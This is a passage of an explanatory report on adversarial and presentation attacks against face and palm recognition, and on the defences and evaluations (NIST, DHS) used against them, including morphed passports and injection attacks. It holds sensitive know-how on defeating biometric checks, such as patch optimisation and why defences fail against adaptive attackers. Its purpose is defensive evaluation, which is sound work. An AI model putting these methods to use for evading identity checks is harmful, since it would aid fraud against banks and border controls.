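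A printed pattern has to work when the wearer turns their head or the light changes. Attackers therefore optimise it over many simulated conditions at once. For evasion, the problem becomes:

minimise over *p* the average, over conditions *c*, of cos(*F*(*c*(*x*, *p*)), *t*)

Here *c*(*x*, *p*) is an image of face *x* wearing pattern *p* under one combination of light, angle, distance and camera noise. The resulting pattern is usually weaker under any single condition than a pattern made for that condition alone, but it works under more conditions.

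### Physical tests on faces and palms

The printed eyeglass frames mentioned earlier, from 2016, were among the first wearable attacks. Researchers have since tried simpler and more adaptable objects. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted stripes and chevrons on volunteers' faces, and Kaznacheev and colleagues printed their grey forehead patch. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, asked volunteers to hold a phone near the mouth while its screen showed a pattern. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAAP*, attached a printed cross to the palm to mislead palmprint recognition, which some shops and offices use for payment and entry.

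| Study | People | Result with the optimised pattern | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues, face paint | 20 | Ten models recognised the person 80.2% of the time on average | 94.9% with random paint, 99.5% with none |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues, forehead patch | 10 | 63–72% of video frames misidentified by the model used to design the patch, 92–99% by another | None in the physical trial |
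| Leonenkova and colleagues, phone screen | 5 | A commercial camera failed to recognise the user in 48–56% of trials | 24–28% with earlier attack patterns |
| Liu and colleagues, palm patch | 10 | "High" success at causing any error, lower for a chosen identity | None in the physical trial |

The face paint study has the most informative design because it separates the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of wearing face paint at all. Random paint accounted for about 5 of the 19 percentage points lost. The weakest model recognised the painted person less than half the time, while several others stayed above 94%.

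Borsukiewicz and colleagues first tried the same pattern on computer-generated pictures of painted faces, where average accuracy fell to 26.2%. On real faces it fell only to 80.2%, so the digital test greatly exaggerated the danger, although it identified the stronger patterns. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which makes matching easier, and the researchers had set each model's threshold on unpainted photographs from the same session. Several volunteers reported that their own phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. These reports are anecdotal but plausible, because phones use a strict threshold, which makes impersonation harder but evasion easier.

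The forehead patch did better against a model its designers had never queried than against the one they had optimised it on, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the second model was easy to confuse. In digital tests by Kaznacheev and colleagues, an unoptimised piece of another person's forehead, pasted on, fooled that model 64% to 68% of the time and the original model only about 6% of the time. The physical trial had no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of its 92–99% success rate an unoptimised patch would also have achieved.

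The phone-screen attack matters because it worked on a commercial camera, using patterns that Leonenkova and colleagues had designed on three research models. On the scale in the previous section, this raises adversarial accessories from a physical laboratory result to a test on a commercial product. Each method had 125 trials but only five participants, so the success rate could be quite different for other people. The attack only kept an authorised user from being recognised, which is of little use to a fraudster but more useful to someone on a watchlist.

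The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes a more worrying test, in which 3D-printed textures worn on the face got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phones and two access-control systems. These textures take more work to make and must fit the wearer closely.

In digital white-box tests, the palm patch of Liu and colleagues caused errors in 92% to 98% of cases on average, depending on the dataset. When they designed the patch on six models and tested it digitally on a seventh, it succeeded 79% to 99% of the time. The physical trial used 400 photographs, 20 per person for each of the two goals, and counted a person as successfully attacked if any one of the 20 worked, which is a very generous measure. If each photograph had an independent 10% chance of causing an error, about 88% of people (1 − 0.9²⁰) would count as successfully attacked. That figure is relevant if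 an attacker gets 20 tries, but not if the terminal locks after three. The trial did not include liveness checks.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to show the network adversarial examples during training. In each round, the developer attacks the current model and then adjusts it to resist the changes just found. *SORA* (2026) sets out the objective of TRADES, a widely used version, which in simplified notation is:

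minimise over *θ* the average of *L*(*F*(*x*), *y*) + *β* × max *D*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*x* + *δ*))

*θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The first term, *L*, penalises wrong answers on ordinary images. The second penalises the largest shift in the output that a change within the budget can cause. A larger *β* makes the network more resistant to such changes but less accurate on ordinary images.

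A claim that a model is "robust" means little without the attack budget, because even models with good results make many errors at larger budgets. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), models for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, classified 92% to 95% of unaltered images correctly. Under attack, their accuracy was 86% to 89% with a budget of 1/255, about two thirds at 4/255 and 43% to 48% at 8/255.

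For faces, *RobFR* (2020) found adversarial training the strongest of the defences it compared, but noted that the resulting models were less accurate on ordinary images and took a lot of computation to train. Kim and colleagues later measured the loss of accuracy on four models from the same project. With the threshold set to accept 0.1% of comparisons between different people, the models accepted only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs. Even the best model rejected about half, far above NIST's 5% target.

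The same four models blocked every attempt by the attack that used 100 score queries, but a matcher that rejects most people will also reject most attackers. When Kim and colleagues loosened the thresholds to the most accurate setting, the models accepted generated faces prepared without queries between 4% and 83% of the time. The models are old and were trained on a fairly small dataset, so adversarial training may not account for all of the lost accuracy.

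Newer methods may lose less accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports on networks that recognise a location from a photograph. Its method lost less than 5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, whereas plain adversarial training lost 13 to 14 points before it improved robustness. This result is encouraging for face matchers, which also compare embeddings, but someone still has to show it on faces at the very low false match rates that banks use.

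Adversarial training also protects a model mainly against the kind of change it was trained on. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that adversarially trained models remain open to other attacks. Liu and colleagues trained three palmprint models on their own adversarial patches, then designed new patches against the resulting models. The new patches succeeded less often, but still often enough that the researchers called the defence partial.

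### Cleaning or rejecting altered inputs

*Purification* is meant to remove the attacker's change before the image reaches the matcher. Simple versions blur the image, compress it as a JPEG or add a little noise. More elaborate ones add noise and then use a diffusion model to reconstruct a clean image. Operators like purification because they can put it in front of an existing matcher without retraining that matcher.

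Simple clean-ups stop many attackers who don't expect them, but are much less effective against an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested clean-ups on pictures of web shops that AI agents had to read. Under an attack that didn't account for the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Under an adaptive attack, it fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are too large to be chance.

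Keeping the choice of purifier secret may not help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues designed an attack against one public diffusion purifier and tried it unchanged on eight others, which used filtering, compression or diffusion. It succeeded 80.4% of the time on average with a perturbation limit of 4/255. All the systems used the same classifier after the purifier, which made the attack easier than it would be against a bank with a private matcher. But switching between purifiers at random gains little if one attack works on most of them.

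Diffusion purifiers can also reduce a recogniser's accuracy on genuine images. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found this loss on pictures that differ slightly from the training data, particularly in colour. A bank's phone login has to work under yellow lamps and with cheap cameras, so the bank should measure the loss on its own customers' photographs.

A *detector* tries to reject altered inputs instead of repairing them. It is usually a second network trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that combine the two approaches and purify only the images a detector has flagged, so that needless processing does not cause genuine users to be rejected.

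Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank receives a million login photographs, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of genuine photographs. It would raise 90 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones. The bank could ask everyone flagged for a second photograph, but it couldn't treat an alarm as proof of fraud.

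The detector is itself a recogniser, so an attacker can search for a change that gets past both the matcher and the detector. This is harder than getting past either one alone, and harder still if the detector relies on different features from the matcher. A vendor who tests the detector only on attacks against the matcher has not measured this added difficulty.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

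None of the defences so far proves that an attack is impossible. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in guarantees, distinguishes robust models, which are hard to fool, from certified ones. For a certified model, it is possible to calculate a distance around a given input within which no change alters the answer.

*Randomised smoothing* provides such a guarantee for almost any recogniser. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the recogniser on all of them and returns the most common answer. If an attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the altered image look much like those of the original, so the share of copies that receive each answer cannot change much.

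*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) gives the safe distance as

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The standard deviation of the noise is *σ*, and *p*A and *p*B are the probabilities of the most frequent answer and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the value below which a standard normal variable falls 99% of the time. If the recogniser can only accept or reject, the runner-up has probability 1 − *p* and the formula shrinks to

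*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58 for pixel values between 0 and 1. *R* limits the length of the change to the whole image. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If the attacker changes each by 8/255, the length is 8/255 × √37,632, or about 6.1, which is more than ten times *R*. A change of length 0.58, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by only about three quarters of one brightness step.

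Patches are even further outside the safe distance. One that covers 600 pixels and changes all three colour values by 0.5 has a length of about 21. More noise would not solve this, because a safe distance of 6.1 at *p* = 0.99 would need *σ* of about 2.6, more than twice the whole range from black to white, and no face would be recognisable under that much noise. The system must also run the matcher hundreds or thousands of times per login to estimate *p*.

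Researchers have adapted smoothing to matchers. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derives a guarantee for embeddings instead of labels, though not for faces. The 2022 study of face recognition applies smoothing to changes in pose, age, smile or eyeglasses. These are closer to what happens in front of a camera than independent changes to pixels are.

Attackers can fool a certified recogniser without breaking its guarantee by altering the image in a way the guarantee does not cover. *Adversarial Image Translation* (2019) compared its natural-looking altered faces with the distance within which a smoothed face matcher's guarantee holds, and found them too different from the originals for it to apply. Kim and colleagues tested a certified face matcher that accepted 84% of genuine pairs at a 0.1% false acceptance rate, much better than the adversarially trained models.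 Their generated faces, which also fell outside the guarantee, fooled it 76% to 91% of the time.

A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. If a matcher accepts a deepfake of Ana with *p* = 0.99, smoothing guarantees that it will still accept slightly altered versions of that deepfake.

### Why defences fail after publication

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective. Single papers have broken eight, nine, ten or thirteen defences at a time. *Keep It Real* (2025) concludes from this history that developers often overstate a defence's strength when they don't test it against strong attacks tailored to it.

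The simplest mistake is to prepare adversarial images against the undefended model and then switch the defence on. This measures how well the defence handles an attacker who doesn't know it exists. A subtler mistake is to hide the gradient without removing the weakness. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers off, so its gradient is useless and PGD can't make progress. An adaptive attacker uses a smooth approximation of that step to calculate how to change the image, then tests the changed image on the real system.

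Random defences can produce similarly misleading test results. If a purifier adds fresh noise on each run, the gradient from a single run is unreliable, so an attack that relies on it will look weak. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) discusses the concern that this makes diffusion purifiers look safer than they are. An attacker can average the gradient over several runs, much as the designer of a printed patch averages over lighting conditions.

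Adaptive attacks used to need an expert for each defence, which made them expensive to commission. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defences, and the best agent broke 21% of them. Coding agents have become much better since then, so that figure is out of date. A buyer should assume that both testers and attackers can produce adaptive attacks more cheaply than the older literature suggests.

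### A test protocol

For a face login like Ana's, a tester can proceed as follows.

1. Write down what the attacker knows. A matcher that runs inside the app calls for a white-box test. For a matcher on the bank's servers, test transfer from several substitute models, including hardened ones, and test queries using exactly what the service returns. Run a white-box test anyway, as an estimate of what happens if the model leaks.

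2. Fix the budgets before seeing any results. Report success at several, such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and separately for patches and wholly generated faces. State the number of queries. Success should approach 100% as the budget grows. If it stalls, or if a black-box attack beats the white-box one, the attack probably has a fault and the result is worthless.

3. Attack the complete system adaptively. The tester needs the code of the purifier, the detector and anything else between the image and the decision, and should optimise against all of it together. Someone other than the developer of the defence should do this, with enough time to try more than one approach.

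4. Make the strongest patterns and wear them in front of the real camera, with the liveness check switched on. Photograph each volunteer with nothing added, with a plain object of the same size, with a random pattern and with the optimised one, in several kinds of light. Report success per attempt and per person. Ten volunteers are too few to show that a system is safe: if the attack fails for all ten, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. About 300 failures without a success would bring that limit down to 1%.

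5. Measure what the defence costs genuine users. Set the threshold again after adding the defence, so that the false match rate (FMR) is the same as before, and compare the share of genuine users rejected. Include poor light, cheap phones and old enrolment photographs. If a defence raises rejections from 1% to 6%, a bank with a million genuine logins a day will turn away 50,000 more of its own customers every day.

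## Checking faces shown to a camera or printed in a document

A volunteer in adversarial face paint still shows the camera a real face, but a fraudster impersonating someone else is more likely to hold up a copy of that person's face. Presentation attack detection (PAD) must detect such copies. Morphed portraits in documents need a separate check.

### How a live face differs from a copy

A liveness check has to establish that the face in front of the camera is the person's own, because a fraudster in a silicone mask would also pass a test for being alive. It can use texture, depth, reflected light, motion and the person's response to a prompt.

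A system can check an image's texture for signs of a copied face without extra equipment. A printer builds colours out of small dots, and paper can't reproduce the full range of tones in a face. A screen's pixel grid can overlap with the grid of the phone's camera sensor to produce wavy bands known as moiré. Developers train a network on many genuine and copied faces until it recognises such traces. A sharper screen, a better print or heavy image compression weakens the traces, so a network trained on old tablets may miss a face shown on a new one.

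Depth distinguishes a real face from a flat image of one. A head is roughly 10 cm deep from the tip of the nose to the ears. A time-of-flight sensor measures this directly by timing light, which takes about 0.7 billionths of a second longer to return from the ears than from the nose. An ordinary camera can estimate depth if the user moves the phone closer, because apparent size is proportional to 1/distance. With the phone 40 cm from the nose, the camera magnifies the nose (40 + 10)/40 = 1.25 times as much as the ears. At 20 cm the ratio is (20 + 10)/20 = 1.5, so the nose has grown by 20% relative to the ears. In a flat photograph, both grow by the same factor.

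Skin, paper, glass and silicone also reflect light differently. Under a near-infrared lamp, a face on a tablet usually disappears, because screens give off almost no infrared light. A phone without such a lamp can flash colours on its screen and check for their reflection on the face. If it picks the colours at random, an old recording will almost certainly show the wrong ones, since six flashes in four colours give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Bright sunlight makes the flashes hard to see.

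A real face is always moving slightly as the person blinks and their muscles shift, and its skin changes colour faintly with each heartbeat. A printed photograph can move only as a sheet of paper, but a replayed video contains all the natural movements, so checking for movement alone won't detect it. Asking the user to blink or turn their head stops most recordings, because the fraudster didn't know the request in advance. If the app asks for only a few standard movements, a bought video may contain the right one.

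| Evidence | Printed photograph | Video on a screen | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Printing dots, dull tones | Pixel grid, moiré | Seams, skin that is too even |
| Depth | Flat | Flat | Similar to a face |
| Reflected light | Reflects like paper | Glare, little infrared | Depends on the material |
| Motion | Stiff | Natural | Real eyes, stiff skin |
| Response to a prompt | None | Usually wrong | Correct, because the wearer can obey |

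A person wearing a mask passes the depth check and can follow instructions, so a system that relies on head turns also needs good evidence from texture or reflected light. An attacker can also follow instructions while using software that animates a victim's face in real time.

### Passive and active checks

Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, define passive PAD as a check on existing images or videos. Active PAD needs the user to interact with the device in real time.

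Passive software works with almost any camera and can run on a remote server. A passport office can apply it to a portrait that a shop took with an ordinary camera, and some border posts use it because their gates have no PAD hardware. But it can only analyse what the picture contains, so with a single still it can't check motion or request another view. An active system controls the capture, so it can collect more evidence, but it takes longer and gives users more chances to make mistakes.

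### NIST's 2023 test of passive software

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 prototype algorithms that 45 developers sent to NIST in early 2023. The test used only stored images that the developers had never seen, and about 20,000 of them showed attacks. The table gives the best result for each type of impersonation attack, so one row can combine results from two algorithms.

| Attack | Images | Attacks missed, with 1% of genuine images rejected | Genuine images rejected, with 1% of attacks missed |
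|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, edges visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, edges cropped out | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The perfect score on silicone masks comes from only 207 images, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.4%, at 95% confidence. NIST also named only the attacks that several developers handled well, and kept the rest secret so that developers would not tune their software to them. The results for the named attacks alone therefore give too favourable an impression of the field.

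The algorithms were generally worse at catching people trying to hide their identity. Only 27 of the 82 attempted this task. The best of them missed 5% of the same silicone masks and 62% of undisclosed type 4, again with 1% of genuine images rejected. An operator who searches for people on a watchlist therefore needs separate results for evasion.

Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the combined score outperformed the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, presumably because the four tended to fail on different images. Some algorithms also made fewer errors on video than on stills, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 54 replay videos and ten mask videos.

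The test is more than three years old, so its results are best treated as a historical record. It also left out active systems, special hardware and the step in which a real person takes a selfie.

### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since tested commercial products at its Maryland Test Facility. Its first demonstration tested six active and 15 passive systems with 661 volunteers, against a benchmark of under 3% for both kinds of error. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. Those were the only four of the 21 to meet the benchmark for missed attacks, if the vendor ID R&D's product page, *IDLive® Face*, is correct. One system accepted 88% of prints and screen images, the simplest attacks in the test.

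No active system met the benchmark for genuine users. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that they rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users. Active systems failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 but 20% of those aged 46 and over, so a bank with many older customers should ask for results by age.

DHS repeated the exercise in 2025 as the Remote Identity Validation Rally, and the results came out in 2026. Paravision (2026), a vendor that took part, describes a test with 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. Class A covered prints and screen replays, class B covered masks and cut-out photographs, and class C covered attacks that needed special hardware or more money.

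DHS set a minimum *threshold* and a stricter *goal* for each measure. The threshold for the BPCER, the share of genuine users rejected, was 5%. For active systems, the goals included an average transaction of no more than 20 seconds and 95% of users satisfied. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports how many systems met at least the threshold:

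| | Active, of 6 | Passive, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | 2 | 8 |
| Attacks accepted (APCER) | 3 | 1 |
| All measures | 1 | 1 |

Only two of the 18 systems met every threshold. The active systems were better at stopping attacks, and the passive ones were better at letting genuine users through, but with so few systems, that pattern may not hold for the whole market.

Three vendors with strong results revealed which entry was theirs.

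| System | Genuine users rejected | Attacks accepted | Time | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | About 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds | Not measured |
| Idemia, active | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds | 93% |
| Identy.io, active | 6% | 0% | 18.1 seconds | 96.3% |

Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the APCER threshold, and its closest passive rival had an error rate about eight times as high. According to Incode, another participant, DHS published each system's result for the type of attack it handled worst, so the 1.7% is Paravision's highest error rate for any type of attack, not an average. Reporting the worst result is useful for security because a fraudster who learns which attack works will keep using it. But a few misses can change the figure a lot when there are few attempts. One miss in 60 would give 1.7%, so buyers should ask for the counts behind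 each rate.

Identy.io's system was the only one to accept no attacks, but it missed the threshold for genuine users, rejecting 6% of them on iPhones. The company's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), gives a figure of 3.4% on Android phones and states that the system asks for no gestures or other user actions. DHS tested it as active because the vendor controlled the whole capture, while passive entries received pictures that the testers had already collected. The best "active" result is therefore no evidence that head turns or blinking work well, though it may show the value of controlling the camera.

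That difference in method also weakens Paravision's claim that its system is about ten times as fast as the best active one. Its 2.3 seconds cover only the analysis of a finished picture, while the 23 seconds for Idemia's system cover the user's whole transaction. The comparison of rejected users has a similar flaw, because passive systems in this test didn't have to help confused users take a usable selfie.

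The type of attack mattered too. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware entered one active and one passive system. The active system blocked every class A and class B attack. The passive system blocked every class C attack but did not meet the overall APCER threshold. A system that stops expensive masks can still fail against cheaper attacks, so testers should include simple attacks even when a product has passed the hard ones.

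### What a laboratory certificate adds

Many vendors advertise a pass from iBeta, an accredited testing laboratory. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* explains that iBeta publishes only that a product passed. To pass, a product must accept no attacks in the test, but it can often reject up to 15% of genuine users. Two products could therefore get the same certificate even if one turns away 1 in 100 genuine users and the other 1 in 7.

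Paravision has an interest in this argument because it did well in the rally, but its rivals' results support the argument too. Identy.io scored 0% on both kinds of error at iBeta's first two levels, but then rejected 6% of genuine iPhone users in the rally. A wider range of people and phones is a more likely cause of those rejections than harder attacks, since genuine users present no attack. A certificate is still useful for excluding products that fail to stop basic attacks, but to choose among the rest, a buyer needs error rates from a test they all took.

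### Real users in poor light

DHS also funded the study by Howard and colleagues, which measured how passive systems perform on genuine users when conditions get worse. In September 2024 the researchers photographed 634 paid volunteers with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. They ran the pictures through nine commercial systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of genuine users.

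All the volunteers took selfies without help from staff, using an app that captured the picture automatically. About half of them also posed in office light of 600 to 650 lux and in a dim enclosure of at most 20 lux, while a staff member guided them and asked for another picture if necessary. A system met the benchmark if it rejected fewer than 3% of users on the phone where it performed worst.

| Conditions | Systems that met the 3% benchmark, of 9 | Average rejection rate | Median |
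|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 7 | 4% | 0% |
| Automatic capture | 4 | 8% | 2% |
| Low light, with staff | 1 | 14% | 4% |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few systems did very badly. One rejected almost nobody in office light on any phone, but in low light it rejected 66% of iPhone users, 38% of Pixel users and 4% of Galaxy users. Another rejected 44% of Galaxy users even in office light. A bank that had tested the first system only on a Galaxy in office light would not have known that it rejected most iPhone users in low light.

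Howard and colleagues estimated the typical effect with a statistical model that allows for differences between vendors and phones. Low light roughly quadrupled the odds of rejection, and automatic capture doubled them. A system that rejects 1.4% of users in office light would therefore reject about 5.4% in low light, or about 2.8% in office light with automatic capture.

The estimate for automatic capture combines the effects of several differences. That app also cropped faces differently on iPhones and Android phones, and the light was warmer than in the staffed office. The estimate is still a reason to be cautious about laboratory figures, because most customers who open an account at home do so with nobody beside them.

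The study measured how often the systems rejected real users. It included no attacks, so it did not measure how often they missed a fake, and software that accepted every picture would have had a perfect score. The one system that rejected fewer than 3% of real users throughout may be accurate, or it may accept fakes too easily. Only a test that included attacks under the same lighting could distinguish the two.

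Poor light can weaken security indirectly. Nearly all users are genuine, so an operator whose system rejects too many of them in the evening will be tempted to loosen the threshold. Howard and colleagues warn that the system may then miss more attacks in good light as well, and a fraudster can choose when and where to try. It would be safer for the app to measure the light first and, if it is too dim, ask the user to switch on a lamp.

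### One passport for two people

A liveness check can't expose a morphed photo once it is in a passport. Suppose Marta applies for a passport with a photo that blends her face with that of Irena, who looks somewhat like her. If the clerk accepts the photo, both women can pass a border gate with the same passport.

Checking a signed chip would have revealed the changes to the Hong Kong cards, but Marta's passport would pass the same check. The government put the morphed photo on the chip and signed it, so the signature confirms only that the photo is the one the passport office accepted.

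Travellers have used such passports at real gates. Slovenia's first known cases date from 2020, when officials caught several passengers on one flight, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*. The passengers had passed through automatic gates before a Polish border guard noticed one of them. They had paid €15,000 to €30,000 and hoped to claim refugee status in Canada. Nobody knows how common morphs are, because offices without a way to detect them cannot count them.

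Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* covers a workshop talk in May 2026 by Mei Ngan, who works on NIST's tests. Over seven years, algorithms from five leading developers had become much better at recognising two photos of the same person, but their resistance to morphs had improved little, if at all. A matcher that tolerates ten years of ageing also tolerates some blending of two people's faces. NIST hopes that a matcher able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs. That seems plausible, but the matcher would have to become stricter about small differences between people while still tolerating ageing.

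### Detecting a morph from one photograph or two

A passport clerk with a new application may have only the submitted picture. *Single-image* detection checks that picture for traces of blending, such as odd shapes around the iris, nostrils and lips, or abrupt changes in skin texture. A border gate also has a live photograph of the traveller, so it can use *differential* detection, which compares the live photograph with the passport portrait and looks for signs that the portrait also contains another person's features.

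NIST gave the best detection rates in August 2025. The single-image figures assume that the software wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs.

| | Single image | Portrait and live photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Morphs from software the detector has trained on | Up to 100% caught | 72–90% caught |
| Morphs from unfamiliar software | Well below 40% caught | 72–90% caught |

Single-image detectors can miss more than 60% of unfamiliar morphs, while the best differential detectors miss 10% to 28%. Differential detectors cope better with new software because they usually build on face recognition and compare identities, which remain relevant whichever program made the morph. Ngan said in her talk that one leading differential algorithm currently detects about 72% of morphs, with one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs.

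These figures are a large improvement on those from July 2020, when *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image algorithms generally missed more than 88% of morphs at the same rate of false alarms. The exception was an algorithm from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own software. A vendor can also get a low miss rate by testing a detector on the same kind of morph it was trained on, so a buyer should ask which programs made the test images.

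Morphs are even harder to detect in paper applications. When an applicant prints a picture and a clerk scans it, printing and scanning blur the traces of blending and add marks of their own. Most of the 2020 algorithms labelled nearly every scanned photograph a morph, while the Bologna algorithm missed many of the morphs it had detected in digital form.

### Setting the detector and investigating its alarms

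In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) suggest that a passport office expecting few morphs set its morph detector's threshold so that staff can examine every alarm. An office that receives 10,000 photographs a day and can investigate 50 false alarms has to keep the false detection rate at 0.5% or lower. If ten of the 10,000 were morphs, a detector that caught 72% of them with a 1% false detection rate would produce about seven correct alarms and 100 false ones. Staff would therefore have to examine each flagged photograph more closely.

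Officers at a border gate have less time for a closer look. If the matcher wrongly rejects 2% of travellers and the morph detector independently flags 1%, about 3% will need an officer. Ngan and Grother say an agency could compensate by loosening the matcher and accepting that more impostors may get through. This would be an odd choice where morphs are a concern, because a looser matcher also accepts morphs that match the traveller less closely. They also suggest skipping the morph check for passports from countries where officials supervise the taking of portraits. That seems the better option, provided the country does this for every applicant.

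When single-image software flags an application, the investigator should inspect the photograph for traces of blending and read the file's metadata. The metadata may include the date, the camera and occasionally the name of a morphing program, though a careful forger will have removed it. For a renewal, the investigator can compare the new photograph with the applicant's earlier ones. A search of the whole passport database may also find a second person with a high but slightly reduced match score. If doubts remain, the office should refuse the photograph, keep it as evidence and ask for a new one that it can trust.

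After a differential alarm at the border, an officer can compare scars, moles and ears, then take a better live photograph. Suppose the matcher normally gives a score of about 0.80 for a passport portrait and its owner, but gave 0.55 at the gate. If bad light caused the low score, the new photograph should score close to 0.80. If it scores only 0.58, while the two live photographs match each other at 0.93, the problem is in the portrait. Ageing, injury or surgery could still explain the mismatch, so Ngan and Grother treat a low score as evidence of a morph mainly when the passport is much less than ten years old. Where the chip also holds fingerprints or an iris image, comparing those is more reliable, because officials usually collected them in person.

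Agencies can also choose officers for their skill at recognising faces. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports a proposal to put "super-recognisers", who have a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces, at the front of the line.

### Taking the photograph under supervision

NIST considers the most effective defence to be stopping applicants from submitting their own pictures, because an applicant who never handles the file can't blend it with another picture. In supervised capture, a trusted employee photographs the applicant in person. To save people a long journey, an agency can authorise photographers at town halls or post offices, as long as it trains and vets them and they send each picture directly to the agency.

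Unattended photo booths offer weaker protection. The booth should encrypt and sign each picture so that nobody can replace it in transit. It also needs presentation attack detection (PAD), because an applicant could hold a tablet showing a morph in front of the lens. Ngan and Grother also allow for a secure phone app, which must detect injection attacks as well.

An office that accepts applications from home can use a detector to flag suspicious ones and ask only those applicants to come to a staffed counter. This costs less than seeing everyone in person, but its reliability depends on the detector. If the office sets the detector strictly, many honest applicants will also have to make the trip.

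For a bank that relies on documents it didn't issue, supervised capture helps only if the issuer has adopted it and the card is genuine. The document track of the DHS rally suggests that software often can't tell whether a card is genuine. Only two of the seven systems kept their acceptance of fake documents within the set limit, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one of the others rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. These results are another reason to use the signed portrait on the chip.

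Supervised capture also takes years to have its full effect. If a country that issues ten-year passports starts supervising capture today, morphs it accepted last month can stay in use for almost another decade, so its border gates will need differential detection in the meantime.

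## Securing the path from the camera to the matcher

Someone who opens a bank account at home, unlike an applicant photographed under supervision, owns the phone that takes the picture and may be able to replace the file before it reaches the matcher. The bank then compares the identity card with a face that was never in front of the phone. This is an injection attack, and a system with a perfect score in every PAD test can still accept one.

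### Why better liveness checks make injection more attractive

An injected video shows none of the signs that PAD is designed to detect, because nobody held a copy up to the camera. If the video is a recording of a real person, even the skin texture and small movements are genuine.

According to *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), a fraudster gains little by showing the camera a deepfake on a screen, because good liveness software easily recognises the screen. Sending the deepfake as a fake video stream avoids that check and keeps the image sharp. Carta directs the testing laboratory CLR Labs and edited the European specification on injection attacks.

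Injection is also easier to repeat. A mask has to fit one victim and someone has to wear it, while software can send a file again and again. Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium makes this point in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026), and mentions an online community with 45,000 users that shares information on such attacks. Okunytė (2026), in *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems*, reports the discovery of a toolkit that makes fake photos and videos look like a live camera feed. ("KYC", or "know your customer", is the banks' term for identity checks.)

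Nobody has a reliable count of these attacks. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites a forecast of more than 4 billion by 2028, from a market report produced with the analyst firm Goode Intelligence. Another Biometric Update article, *IAD procurement testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*, quotes the head of Goode Intelligence as expecting more than 300 million in 2028. The first figure may be a running total and the second may cover a single year, but neither is reliable enough for a bank to use in planning.

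### Separating the route from the content

The European specification, CEN/TS 18099, describes an injection attack by its route and its content. The route, or "injection attack method", is the way in which the fake data enters. The content, or "injection attack instrument", is the picture or video itself. Carta lists two broad kinds of route and three kinds of content:

| | Categories | Examples of defences |
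|---|---|---|
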